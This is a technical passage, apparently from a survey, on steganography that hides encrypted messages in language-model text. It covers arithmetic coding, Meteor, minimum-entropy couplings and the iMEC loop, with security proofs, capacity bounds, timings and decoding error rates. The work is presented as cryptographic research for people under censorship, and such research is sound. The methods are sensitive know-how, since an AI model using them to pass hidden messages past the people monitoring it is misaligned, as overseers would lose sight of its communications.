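The argument is short, and it favours *SparSamp*. An arithmetic coder does not look up the same number in the same intervals twice. After a token with the interval from *a* to *b*, it divides that interval in proportion to the new probabilities. This is equivalent to keeping the original intervals and replacing *r* with its relative position inside the old one:

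$$r' = \frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

If *r* was uniform between 0 and 1, the token reveals only that *r* lies between *a* and *b*. So *r*′ is also uniform between 0 and 1, whichever token came out, and the next token has its usual probabilities. The earlier message fraction, 0.6875, first picks B. Its relative position in B's interval is 0.2375/0.30, or about 0.79, which picks C. A coder that looked up 0.6875 again would have picked B a second time.

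The coder therefore uses only the randomness that earlier tokens left over. Ding and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about Le's original construction, that its security reduces to that of the encryption if the compression is perfect. *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018) bounds the average code length for a whole sequence at two bits above its entropy. Over a long sequence, that excess is negligible per symbol, which would be impossible if reuse leaked a fixed amount at every token.

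Yan and Murawaki make this criticism of a plain range coder, a close relative of the arithmetic coder. Its published algorithm also rescales the interval after each token. Their other objection, that rounding distorts the probabilities, is sound. Rounding could also explain the somewhat higher divergence that Kaptchuk and colleagues measured for arithmetic coding and attributed to reuse.

Ziegler and colleagues' system has two other weaknesses, neither of which comes from the way it narrows the interval. The first is that it compresses the message but doesn't encrypt it, so a warden with the same model could read the message.

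The second problem is that the stegotext depends only on the message and the prompt. In the chosen-hiddentext game, a warden could submit the same message twice with the same history and get identical texts, which ordinary sampling would almost never produce. Encrypting with the same key bits both times would not help. The sender needs new key bits for each message, and Meteor gets them automatically because its generator advances as it produces bits.

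Meteor's masks thus fix a leak that occurs only when a coder restarts its interval at every token, as Meteor does. Bai and colleagues explain that a coder can't combine these masks with an interval that keeps narrowing from token to token, because flipping bits scatters the interval. Suppose the receiver learns from a token that the masked number is 011, 100 or 101, which are consecutive. If the mask was 010, the message bits must be 001, 110 or 111, which are not consecutive, so the receiver no longer has a single interval to carry over to the next token. Bai and colleagues instead add a pseudorandom number to the message fraction, wrapping around at 1, because this shifts the interval without scattering it.

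### The security proof

Meteor's proof, like *SparSamp*'s, is a reduction that converts any successful warden into a successful attack on the pseudorandom generator. The attacker must determine whether a source of bits is the generator or truly random. The attacker lets the warden choose messages and runs Meteor's encoder on them, but takes every mask from the unknown source. The attacker then gives the warden's verdict as its own answer.

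If the source is the generator, the warden has been reading real stegotext. If the source is truly random, then every *r* is uniform whatever the message was, because flipping fixed bits at random gives random bits. In that case the warden has been reading ordinary samples. The attacker is therefore exactly as good at telling the two sources apart as the warden is at telling the two kinds of text apart:

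$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{generator}} = \mathrm{Adv}_{\text{warden}}$$

A secure generator makes both sides negligible. Kaptchuk and colleagues use HMAC_DRBG, a generator that the US standards agency NIST specifies.

The same reduction would work for an arithmetic coder with exact arithmetic, unlimited pseudorandom ciphertext and new key bits for each message. Meteor's version is simpler because each token has its own mask, so the proof doesn't have to account for what earlier tokens left over. Meteor also starts each lookup at full 32-bit precision, whereas an arithmetic coder keeps dividing a shrinking interval.

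The published proof is a sketch, and it does not cover how a text ends. Meteor's encoder stops as soon as it has sent the last message bit, so the final token always sends at least one bit. In the four-token example, a stegotext could never end in B, whereas 30% of ordinary samples of a preset length would. Both GPT-2 samples in the paper's appendix break off mid-sentence. A sender could avoid this problem by continuing to sample normally up to a stopping point that does not depend on the message, provided the receiver knows the message's length.

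### How much capacity the scheme guarantees

Kaptchuk and colleagues estimate capacity by assuming that a token's interval, of width *p*, begins at a random point between 0 and 1. For the interval to share its first *j* digits, it has to fit inside one of the 2ʲ equal cells of width 1/2ʲ. That happens with probability 1 − 2ʲ*p*, as long as the interval is no wider than a cell. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of shared digits, in a form equivalent to theirs:

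$$E(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{g} (1 - 2^j p), \qquad g = \lfloor -\log_2 p \rfloor$$

For tokens with a probability of at most one half, this implies their lower bound:

$$E(p) \ge \tfrac12(-\log_2 p) - \tfrac12$$

(The paper derives the bound from one term of its sum. That shortcut fails at *p* = 1/4, where the term is zero, but the full sum gives exactly the half bit that the bound requires.)

Averaged over all tokens, Meteor carries at least (H − 1)/2 bits, where H is the entropy in bits. For the four-token distribution, this bound is 0.39 bits, far below the actual 1.05. Because the bound is an average over positions, an individual token can fall short of it. Token B should carry at least 0.37 bits by this estimate but carries none.

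On this basis, Kaptchuk and colleagues call Meteor's throughput asymptotically optimal, meaning that it grows in proportion to the entropy. The full sum implies a better bound than one half, because it is never more than two bits below −log₂ *p*. Under the same assumption, a distribution with 10 bits of entropy would therefore carry at least 8 bits.

Losing two bits per token matters little when the model is uncertain, but it is a severe loss when the model is confident. Meteor never sends any bits with a token whose probability is above 50%, because the token's interval always contains the midpoint. A token with a probability of 90% carries 0.15 bits of information. Arithmetic coding accumulates these fractions, so about seven such tokens send one bit, while Meteor discards them. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* makes this criticism and notes that very low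 entropy is common in large language models. A better model can therefore reduce Meteor's utilization as well as its raw capacity.

### Reordering the tokens

How often a token appears depends only on the width of its interval, so sender and receiver can put the intervals in any order they both know how to compute. A good order is less likely to put a high-probability token across the midpoint. Kaptchuk and colleagues give an example with three tokens of probability 3%, 49% and 48%, and an entropy of 1.16 bits. In that order, the 49% token crosses the midpoint and sends nothing, while the 3% token sends 5 bits and the 48% token sends 1, for an average of 0.63 bits. With the 3% token in the middle, each of the large tokens sends 1 bit and the average rises to 0.97.

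Finding the best order is hard, so Meteor uses a greedy method. It divides the space into 2^⌈*H*⌉ buckets, where ⌈*H*⌉ is the entropy rounded up to a whole number. It then places the tokens' intervals from largest to smallest, each in the bucket where it would share the most digits. An interval too large for its bucket extends into the next ones and may displace intervals already there. For very large vocabularies, Meteor places only the large intervals this way and puts each small one in the first bucket with space.

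Reordering can't improve the four-token example. No combination of its probabilities adds up to exactly one half, so in any order one token crosses the midpoint and sends no bits. A and B can send at most one bit each, C two and D three. Even if the token that crosses is the one that would add least to the average, the average is at most 1.05 bits.

On real models the results were mixed. Besides GPT-2, Kaptchuk and colleagues tested two small models that generate one character at a time. They trained one on Wikipedia and the other on HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a browser sends with each request. The figures are for a 160-byte message:

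| Model | Bits per token | Bits per token, reordered | Stegotext (bytes) | Stegotext, reordered (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.09 | 4.11 | 1,976 | 1,391 |
| Wikipedia characters | 0.64 | 0.83 | 2,002 | 1,547 |
| HTTP headers | 0.21 | 0.18 | 6,144 | 7,237 |

With GPT-2, capacity rises from 3.09 to 4.11 bits, a 33% increase. Kaptchuk and colleagues report a 24.8% increase, but that figure is the corresponding reduction in the number of tokens. They attribute the poor result for HTTP headers to the greedy method, which may do badly with heavily skewed distributions. They also point out that a different token can lead the model into a passage with less entropy, so a better order at one step does not guarantee a shorter text.

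### Speed on a desktop, a laptop and a phone

Without reordering, the GPT-2 stegotext in the table is about 12 times as long as the message, compared with 149 to 871 times for the repaired rejection sampler. Meteor took 18 seconds in total to load the model, encode and decode on the desktop GPU. The rejection sampler needed at least 43 seconds on the same kind of machine for a message one tenth as long. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the rejection sampler is a public-key scheme and Meteor requires a shared key. Kaptchuk and colleagues suggest combining them, using the rejection sampler to send a key and Meteor to send everything after that. Encryption keys are commonly 16 bytes long, so sending the key would take between 2.3 and 13.6 kilobytes of text.

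A separate test with a shorter prompt compared three devices:

| Device | Encoding (seconds) | Decoding (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop with GPU | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Laptop without GPU | 41.2 | 40.3 |
| Phone (iPhone X) | 473.6 | 457.6 |

Decoding takes nearly as long as encoding because the receiver must also run the model once per token. Reordering added only 0.5% to the total time on the laptop, where the model was slow, but 69% on the desktop, where the model was fast. Encoding time grew roughly in proportion to message length, but varied more for long messages because some texts had low-entropy passages.

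Kaptchuk and colleagues also tried shortening the message before hiding it, by replacing each token with its number in GPT-2's vocabulary. This cut the stegotext from 1,976 bytes to 938 and roughly halved the time on the laptop, but it works only for messages in English. The researchers expected an ordinary compression program to do about as well.

Even with a smaller version of GPT-2, the phone needed almost eight minutes to encode a message and about as long to decode it. Kaptchuk and colleagues measured these times on a simulator and checked that a real iPhone X performed similarly. They included a phone because people under censorship do most of their sensitive communication on phones, and they hoped faster hardware would make the scheme usable there.

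## Why is perfect security a coupling problem?

Arithmetic coding and Meteor each start from a rule for choosing tokens, and the proof of security comes afterwards. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues instead began by asking which encoders leave the covertext distribution exactly unchanged, and found that each of them amounts to filling in a table called a coupling.

A coupling of two random quantities is a table of joint probabilities whose row and column totals must match the two distributions. In steganography the rows are encrypted messages and the columns are covertexts. For a single encrypted bit and the four example tokens, one coupling is:

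| Bit | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 |

The row totals are 0.50 because encryption makes 0 and 1 equally likely, and the column totals are the model's probabilities. The cells can hold any non-negative numbers that add up to these totals.

The sender reads the table by rows. The row for 0 totals 0.50, with 0.45 for A and 0.05 for D, so to send a 0, the sender writes A 90% of the time and D 10% of the time. To send a 1, the sender writes B, C or D with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The receiver reads the table by columns, where A means 0, B and C mean 1, and D is equally likely to mean 0 or 1.

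### The condition for perfect security

Let *X* be the encrypted message and *S* the stegotext. An encoder *f* may make random choices, so it is a list of probabilities, one for each output *c* given each message *x*. A coupling γ induces the encoder if those probabilities are the cells of row *x* divided by the row's total:

$$P(f(x)=c) = \frac{\gamma(x,c)}{P(X=x)}$$

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that an encoder is perfectly secure if and only if some coupling of the encrypted message with the covertext induces it.

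Suppose first that the encoder is perfectly secure. The cell in row *x* and column *c* holds the probability of message *x* times the probability that the encoder turns *x* into *c*. Row *x* adds up to the probability of *x*, because the encoder always outputs something. Column *c* adds up to the probability that the stegotext is *c*, which perfect security makes equal to the probability that the covertext is *c*. The row and column totals are both correct, so the table is a coupling.

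Now suppose that a coupling induces the encoder. The probability that the stegotext is *c* is the sum, over all messages *x*, of the probability of *x* times the probability that the encoder produces *c* from *x*. Each term is the cell in row *x* and column *c*, so the sum is the column total, which is the probability that the covertext is *c*. The stegotext and covertext therefore have the same distribution, and the KL divergence between them is zero.

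The proof is short because perfect security is already a condition on column totals. The result is still useful because it reduces finding a secure encoder to choosing a table. It applies at any scale, since a column can represent a single token or a whole letter.

The sender therefore usually has to randomize. An encoder that makes no random choices puts each row's whole probability into one cell, so with an *L*-bit message every column total is a multiple of 1/2ᴸ, which cannot equal 0.45 however long the message is.

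Wang and Moulin describe a scheme of Cachin's that works like rejection sampling, except that the sender searches a database for a covertext whose label equals the message. They call it perfectly secure for any covertext distribution, but the table's column totals are correct only if all labels are equally likely, because each row contains only the covertexts with one label. One-bit labels on the four example tokens cannot meet that condition.

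### Which coupling conveys the most

Perfect security does not guarantee that the receiver learns anything. A sender could ignore the message and sample normally from the model. Each cell in the joint probability table is then the product of its row and column totals. This is a valid coupling, but the stegotext is independent of the message.

The amount that the receiver does learn is the mutual information *I(X;S)*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the message from seeing the stegotext. It is related to the entropies by

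$$I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) - H(X,S)$$

where *H(X,S)* is the joint entropy, the entropy of the whole table of cells. Under perfect security the first two terms are constants. *H(X)* is the message length in bits, because encryption makes all messages equally likely, and *H(S)* is the entropy of the covertext, because stegotext has the same distribution. An encoder therefore maximizes the mutual information exactly when it minimizes the joint entropy. Every perfectly secure encoder is a coupling, so the most informative ones are exactly those that a minimum-entropy coupling induces. This is the second theorem of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues.

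(Their statement concerns the original message rather than the encrypted one, on the grounds that encryption is one-to-one. The two quantities are equal for a receiver who has the key, provided that the original message is itself uniformly random.)

Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk (2013) introduced the term "minimum entropy coupling" in *On the Entropy of Couplings* and noted that "maximum mutual information coupling" would be an equally good name. They also noted that the independent table always has the highest joint entropy, so normal sampling is both the simplest perfectly secure encoder and the worst.

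### A two-bit message

With a uniform two-bit message, each of the four rows totals 0.25. The greedy method from *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) is a simple way to fill in the table. It finds the largest remaining row total and the largest remaining column total, puts as much probability as possible in the cell where they meet, subtracts that amount from both totals, and repeats.

The first step matches message 00 with token A and fills a cell with 0.25, leaving A with 0.20. The second matches message 01 with token B, again with 0.25, leaving B with 0.05. A is now the largest remaining token, so message 10 gets its remaining 0.20. Message 11 then takes all of C, followed by all of D. The last 0.05 of message 10 goes to B.

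| Message | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 |

The method keeps large probabilities whole because splitting one always adds entropy. An undivided 0.25 contributes 0.50 bits to the joint entropy, whereas 0.20 and 0.05 together contribute 0.68. The six cells have a joint entropy of 2.42 bits, so the token conveys

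$$I(X;S) = 2 + 1.78 - 2.42 = 1.36 \text{ bits}$$

The sender always writes A to send 00 and B to send 01. To send 10, the sender chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. To send 11, the sender chooses C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. Over all messages, A appears with probability (1 + 0.8)/4, which is exactly 0.45.

A receiver who sees A knows that the message was 00 or 10, with odds of 0.25 to 0.20, or about 56% to 44%. The second bit must be 0, but the first is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. The receiver's uncertainty has dropped from 2 bits to 0.99, so A conveys 1.01 bits. B conveys 1.35 bits, since the message is 01 five times out of six when B appears. C and D each convey the full 2 bits, because only 11 produces them.

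Of the token's 1.78 bits of entropy, 0.42 come from the sender's random choices. For example, the sender can encode 11 as either C or D, and that choice gives the receiver no information about the message.

The greedy method finds the minimum here, though it does not always do so. Kovačević and colleagues show that a minimum-entropy coupling is always at a corner of the set of couplings, and with these totals every cell at a corner is a multiple of 0.05. Only A and B are large enough to hold a whole message, and each has room for only one, so at least two messages have to be split. Splitting a message into 0.20 and 0.05 adds the least entropy, but after A and B have each taken a whole message, only A has 0.20 left, so only one message can be split that way. The next best split, 0.15 and 0.10, is used for the other. Splitting three messages would add more entropy than these two splits, even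 if all three were split into 0.20 and 0.05.

### Intervals are couplings too

The interval lookup of the earlier coders also yields a coupling if the sender pads the message with endless random bits. Read as a binary fraction, the padded message 01 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.50. A's interval ends at 0.45, so the sender picks A 80% of the time and B otherwise. Each cell of the table is the length of the overlap between a message's interval and a token's interval.

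With the tokens in the order A, B, C, D, the overlaps are 0.25, 0.20, 0.05, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The greedy method produces the same six values but assigns them to different messages, so this coupling also conveys 1.36 bits. Kovačević and colleagues note that minimum-entropy couplings need not be unique.

In the order A, C, B, D, three messages straddle a boundary between tokens instead of two:

| Coupling | Non-zero cells | Joint entropy (bits) | Bits conveyed |
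|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 16 | 3.78 | 0 |
| Intervals, order A, C, B, D | 7 | 2.67 | 1.12 |
| Intervals, order A, B, C, D | 6 | 2.42 | 1.36 |
| Greedy method | 6 | 2.42 | 1.36 |

All four are perfectly secure, so arithmetic coding with random padding and exact arithmetic also meets the condition. However, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured divergences far above the level of rounding error in the published implementation.

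The choice of coupling also matters less as the message gets longer. With a ten-bit message and the order A, B, C, D, only two of the 1,024 possible messages straddle a boundary, and the information lost to the sender's random choices falls from 0.42 bits to less than 0.002. A minimum-entropy coupling could recover at most that much at this token.

A sender and receiver who share randomness can convey more than the theorem's maximum. Suppose the sender treats the four messages as the fractions 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, adds a random offset between 0 and 1, and wraps around at 1. The result is uniform, so the tokens keep their probabilities. Yan and Murawaki's range coder applies such a shift at every token, with offsets from a generator that sender and receiver share. For any offset in the four-token example, two of the messages produce the same token and the other two each produce a token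 of their own. A receiver who knows the offset learns 1.5 bits on average, compared with the theorem's maximum of 1.36.

This does not contradict the theorem, because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider encoders that use the key only to encrypt the message, and they assume the receiver cannot see the sender's random choices. If the offset is unknown, the token is independent of the message, so the coupling between them is the useless one in the first row of the table. A minimum-entropy coupling is optimal when the sender's choices are private, but the sender and receiver can do better if they share randomness.

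### From information to a decoded message

Mutual information is an average, and a high value does not mean the receiver can read the message. In the two-bit example, the receiver's best guess is 00 after A, 01 after B and 11 after C or D. These guesses are right 75% of the time, but always wrong when the message is 10. In the one-bit example, the token conveys 0.90 bits and the best guess is right 95% of the time.

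Error-free decoding from a fixed table requires each column to have only one non-zero cell. The tokens would have to fall into groups whose total probabilities exactly match those of the messages, which almost never happens with a language model. The receiver can instead wait for later tokens to resolve any ambiguity left by the first. In *Distributional Information Embedding*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that the highest rate at which decoding errors vanish as the text grows longer is the entropy of the model's output, unless the sender may distort the text. For a text of fixed length, a designer has to establish correct decoding separately from security, as *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* does with a proof for each.

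### Perfect security before language models

Earlier perfectly secure schemes avoided decoding errors or the need to know probabilities by assuming that the covertext had a simple structure. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2011) begins with a source that draws each symbol independently from the same distribution, which nobody needs to know. The sender takes two symbols. If they differ, say *a* and *b*, the orders *ab* and *ba* are equally likely whatever the distribution, so the sender transmits *ab* for a 0 and *ba* for a 1. If they are the same, the sender transmits them unchanged and hides nothing.

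Decoding is always correct because the number of hidden bits depends on the covertext. But the rate is only 0.34 bits per token out of an available 1.78, because two draws from the four-token distribution differ 67.5% of the time.

Longer blocks can carry more message bits per symbol, since the sender can choose among all the orderings of a block. Three different symbols have six orderings, which the scheme divides into a group of four and a group of two. If the source produces an ordering in the group of four, the sender replaces it with the member of that group that two message bits select. Otherwise, one message bit selects a member of the group of two. This averages 1.67 bits per block and keeps all six orderings equally likely. The loss from unequal groups is always less than two bits per block, so the rate approaches the source's entropy as the blocks grow.

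Ryabko and Ryabko extend the method to Markov sources, in which each symbol depends only on the previous *k*. The sender chooses among sequences that begin and end with the same *k* symbols as the original and contain each run of *k* + 1 symbols as many times as the original does. These sequences all have the same probability. The scheme needs no key beyond the one that encrypts the message. A warden can also run the decoder, but gets only random-looking bits, as they would from any innocent text.

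Wang and Moulin also assumed independent symbols, but they covered senders who must hide the message in a given covertext without changing it too much. The sender shuffles the covertext's positions with a secret permutation, applies a watermarking code that preserves how often each symbol occurs, and reverses the shuffle. This makes every ordering with the same symbol counts equally likely, as it would be for an independent source. The permutation requires a large key, about 525 bits for 100 symbols.

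Limiting how much the sender may change the covertext reduces the capacity. If the covertext is a string of fair coin flips and the sender may alter at most 10% of them, the capacity is 0.47 bits per symbol. Without a limit, the sender can ignore the given covertext and generate a new one, and the capacity rises to the full entropy, here 1 bit per symbol. Wang and Moulin thought this impractical because covertexts have complicated distributions that are hard to sample, but language models have since made such sampling routine.

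The symbols in human prose are neither independent nor a Markov chain, and Ryabko and Ryabko prove that some assumption about the source is unavoidable. They consider a source that picks uniformly from a patternless list of half of all strings of length *n*. A perfectly secure encoder can output only strings on the list, and it must use a substantial share of them to hide a fixed number of bits per symbol. The length of the encoder's program must therefore grow exponentially with *n*, as if the program contained the list.

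Schroeder de Witt and colleagues drop the assumptions about structure and assume instead that sender, receiver and warden all know the covertext distribution. In practice, the language model supplies this distribution, so the encoder doesn't have to contain a description of it. They concede that full access to the distribution is often unrealistic, and that what people normally write changes over time and with context. They build a method on the two theorems and describe it as the first with perfect security for arbitrary covertext distributions. The method constructs its couplings piece by piece, because a table with a column for every possible letter would be too large to write out.

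### If the warden can change the text

Both theorems also assume a passive warden. A coupling fixes the distribution of what the sender writes, but if a warden alters a token, the receiver looks in the wrong column. Wang and Moulin calculate the capacity that remains when an active warden may flip a given share of the symbols, for fair-coin covertext that the sender can choose freely. If the warden may flip 10% of them, capacity falls from 1 bit per symbol to 0.53. Requiring perfect security does not lower capacity further in this symmetric case, although it can in others.

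In *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, Liu and Li (2026) bound the probability of failure for a single transmission, without assuming long sequences or independent symbols. The receiver does not know which attack the warden has chosen from a permitted set. However, the sender only has to keep the stegotext close to a given covertext, not preserve the covertext's distribution, so a low probability of failure doesn't show whether the warden can detect the message. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest combining couplings with error-correcting codes, but leave that to future work.

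## How does minimum-entropy coupling work on a whole text?

GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so a coupling table for texts of 100 tokens would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ columns, and an 80-bit message would need 10²⁴ rows. A table for a single token is small enough to write out, but finding the best coupling is still hard.

### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

Kovačević and colleagues prove that computing a minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

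The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose the message is one fair bit and the tokens have probabilities of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. If some of these numbers added up to 50, the sender could use those tokens for 0 and the others for 1. Each token would then belong to only one message, and the joint entropy would equal the entropy of the tokens, its lowest possible value. Anyone who could find the minimum-entropy coupling would therefore know whether such a split exists.

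Four tokens can be divided between the two messages in eight essentially different ways, and none of them works here. For 50 tokens, there are about 560 trillion ways. With many possible messages, the problem remains hard even if the probabilities have few digits, so rounding them does not help in general.

Exact methods are practical only for small tables. *An Explicit Description of Extreme Points of the Set of Couplings* (2025) gives results for tables of up to five rows and five columns, and reports that a personal computer could not handle six of each. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (Compton, Katz and colleagues, 2023) presents faster exact algorithms, but they still take exponential time.

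### The greedy approximation

In practice, the sender uses an approximation such as the greedy method from the two-bit example. Kocaoglu and colleagues introduced this method in *Entropic Causal Inference*. Each step uses up at least one row or column total, so a table with 1,024 rows and 50,000 columns has at most 51,023 non-zero cells out of 51.2 million. If the program keeps the totals sorted, the running time grows as *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of possible outcomes.

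Rossi proved in 2019 that the joint entropy of a greedy coupling is at most one bit above the minimum. Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro proved the same bound for a different algorithm in *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019). Compton and colleagues then lowered the bound for the greedy method to about 0.53 bits and showed by counterexample that this lower bound doesn't hold for the other algorithm.

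Such a proof has to compare the greedy result with a minimum that nobody can compute, so it uses a lower bound on that minimum. Compton and colleagues' bound relies on the fact that no cell can be larger than its row total or its column total. In the two-bit example, D's total probability of 0.10 must lie in cells of at most 0.10, and C's 0.15 in cells of at most 0.15. The remaining 0.75 must lie in cells of at most 0.25, because each message has only that much. Smaller cells contribute more entropy for the same total probability, so every coupling satisfies

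$$H(X,S) \ge 0.10(3.32) + 0.15(2.74) + 0.75(2) \approx 2.24 \text{ bits}$$

The greedy table has a joint entropy of 2.42 bits, so this calculation alone shows that it is within 0.18 bits of the minimum. The lower bound that earlier proofs used is only 2 bits here.

### What the loss means over many tokens

Each bit of excess joint entropy means the token carries one less bit of the message, though the text stays perfectly secure. This loss can recur at every token, so over 100 tokens the total can reach 100 bits under the one-bit guarantee and 53 bits under the newer one.

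This loss matters more when the model's entropy is low. At the 5.86 bits per token that Yan and Murawaki measured for GPT-2, a loss of 0.53 bits is 9% of the entropy. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* reports only 0.69 bits per token for Llama 3 answering questions. At that entropy, the one-bit bound guarantees nothing, and the newer bound guarantees at most 0.16 bits per token.

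These are worst cases. In the two-bit example, the greedy method loses nothing to approximation.

### The iMEC loop

The sender can handle long texts by coupling one token at a time and tracking what the receiver has learned. The idea comes from *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), in which a software agent sends a message through its actions in a task. Before each action, the agent couples the receiver's current belief about the message with the probabilities of the available actions. One agent transmitted images through its moves in the video game Pong while playing well.

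Schroeder de Witt and colleagues replaced the actions with tokens and called the method iMEC, for iterative minimum-entropy coupling. The sender encrypts the message and divides it into blocks, for example eight blocks of 10 bits. For each block, the sender keeps a belief, a list of the probabilities that a reader of the text so far would give to the block's 1,024 possible values. At first, all 1,024 are equally likely. The sender then repeats these steps:

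1. Find the block whose belief has the highest entropy.
2. Run the model to get the next-token distribution.
3. Couple that block's belief with the next-token distribution, using the greedy method.
4. Go to the row for the block's true value and draw a token with the probabilities in that row.
5. Update the belief by taking the column for that token and dividing it by the column total.

The receiver follows the same steps but reads each token from the stegotext instead of drawing it. Because the beliefs depend only on the text, both sides always have the same beliefs and choose the same block. When the text ends, the receiver takes the most probable value of each block and decrypts the result.

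Splitting an 80-bit message into eight 10-bit blocks means tracking only 8,192 probabilities, whereas tracking the whole message at once would require about 10²⁴. The blocks can be tracked separately because encrypted bits are independent, so learning one block reveals nothing about the others.

The sender picks the most uncertain block because a token can't convey more information about a block than the receiver still lacks. If a token has 6 bits of entropy and the block has only 4 bits of uncertainty left, at least 2 bits of the token's entropy go unused.

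### A second token

Suppose the message is a single two-bit block, 10, and the first token is A. As before, the belief is then 56% for 00 and 44% for 10, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty.

The next table has a row for each remaining value. If the model gives the same four probabilities again, the greedy method produces this coupling:

| Message | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
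| 00 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Total | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 1 |

To send 10, the sender now writes B 67.5% of the time and C otherwise. After B, the receiver knows that the message is 10. After C, the receiver assigns a probability of 96% to 10 and 4% to 00, which leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty. A third token would probably be enough to identify the message.

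On average, the second token conveys 0.96 of the 0.99 bits that were missing. But it has 1.78 bits of entropy, so nearly half goes unused. With a longer message, the sender would have coupled this token with another block that had more uncertainty.

### Why the text still follows the model

The row totals of the second table are 0.556 and 0.444 because these are the probabilities of the two values once A has appeared. If the sender had reused the first table, a message of 00 would have produced A again, and 10 would have produced A or B. The second token would have been A 91% of the time and never C or D, which a warden could have noticed.

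With the updated belief, the probabilities are exact. Let *b(x)* be the probability that the block has the value *x*, given the text so far. The sender then draws token *c* with probability γ(*x*,*c*)/*b(x)*. Averaged over the possible values, the probability of *c* is

$$P(c \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_x b(x)\,\frac{\gamma(x,c)}{b(x)} = \sum_x \gamma(x,c) = p(c)$$

where *p(c)* is the model's own probability for the token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these terms, so it is also the same as the model's. Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, prove this by induction on the number of tokens. The argument does not require the coupling to be a good one, and it holds whichever block the sender picks, provided the choice depends only on the text so far.

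No comparable result exists for capacity. Sokota and colleagues show that if a single belief covers the whole message, each step approximately minimizes the joint entropy given the earlier steps. When the message is split into separate blocks, the method is a heuristic, and nobody has proved how close the coupling of the whole text comes to the minimum joint entropy.

### Block size and running time

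Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested three block sizes with 80-bit messages. The coupling ran on a single processor core, and they compared its running time with the time needed to run the model itself:

| Block size | Possible values per block | Time for coupling, compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about a tenth |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | about the same |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | about ten times |

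Larger blocks generally carried more bits per token. This is probably because the sender always uses the next token to encode the most uncertain block, so the uncertainty of all the blocks falls at about the same pace. Towards the end, every block has less uncertainty left than a token has entropy, so each remaining token wastes some of its entropy. A message with fewer, larger blocks needs fewer of these final tokens.

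The table comes from tests on models with restricted output. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues limited GPT-2 to its 40 most likely tokens in one test and used a different cutoff in another. When Yan and Murawaki used GPT-2's whole vocabulary, iMEC hid 27 bits per second. At that speed, a 128-bit message takes almost 5 seconds, while their own range coder takes less than a tenth of a second.

iMEC is even slower with newer models. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* reports that a reimplementation of iMEC took between 3.5 and 5.9 seconds per token on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, compared with about 0.03 seconds for ordinary sampling. At that rate, a 500-token text would take roughly 30 to 50 minutes.

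The same paper attributes this to the larger vocabularies and gives iMEC's computation per token as proportional to 2ᴮ|*V*|, the number of cells in the full table, where *B* is the block size in bits and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The greedy method fills at most 2ᴮ + |*V*| − 1 of those cells, so a program that stored only the non-zero ones should be considerably faster.

### When the sender can stop

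An iMEC receiver makes a best guess at the message, whereas arithmetic coding and Meteor recover bits that the text determines with certainty. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues stop generating text when every block has less than 0.1 bits of uncertainty left. In the two-bit example, a sender who had written A and C would have to continue, because 0.23 bits of uncertainty remain.

An uncertainty below 0.1 bits means that the most likely value has a probability of at least 98.7%, so the rule alone would allow up to 1.3% of blocks to be wrong. The measured error rate was much lower, at less than one wrong bit in a million. In most cases the last tokens probably leave only one possible value, as A, B and D do in the second table above. A lower threshold reduces the error rate further but makes the text longer.

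The main experiments hid 1.2 million bits in total, over 1,000 runs for each of 15 combinations of channel and block size. The error rate presumably covers all these runs together, since a single combination has too few bits to establish such a low rate.

The reimplementation on larger models was much less reliable:

| Model and task | Entropy in ordinary sampling (bits per token) | Bits decoded correctly |
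|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, answering questions | 0.69 | 84.3% |
| Mistral, answering questions | 0.95 | 88.3% |
| Llama 3, Chinese social media posts | 1.33 | 86.3% |
| Qwen, answering questions | 2.08 | 99.5% |
| Mistral, Chinese social media posts | 2.20 | 98.5% |
| Qwen, Chinese social media posts | 3.57 | 99.9% |

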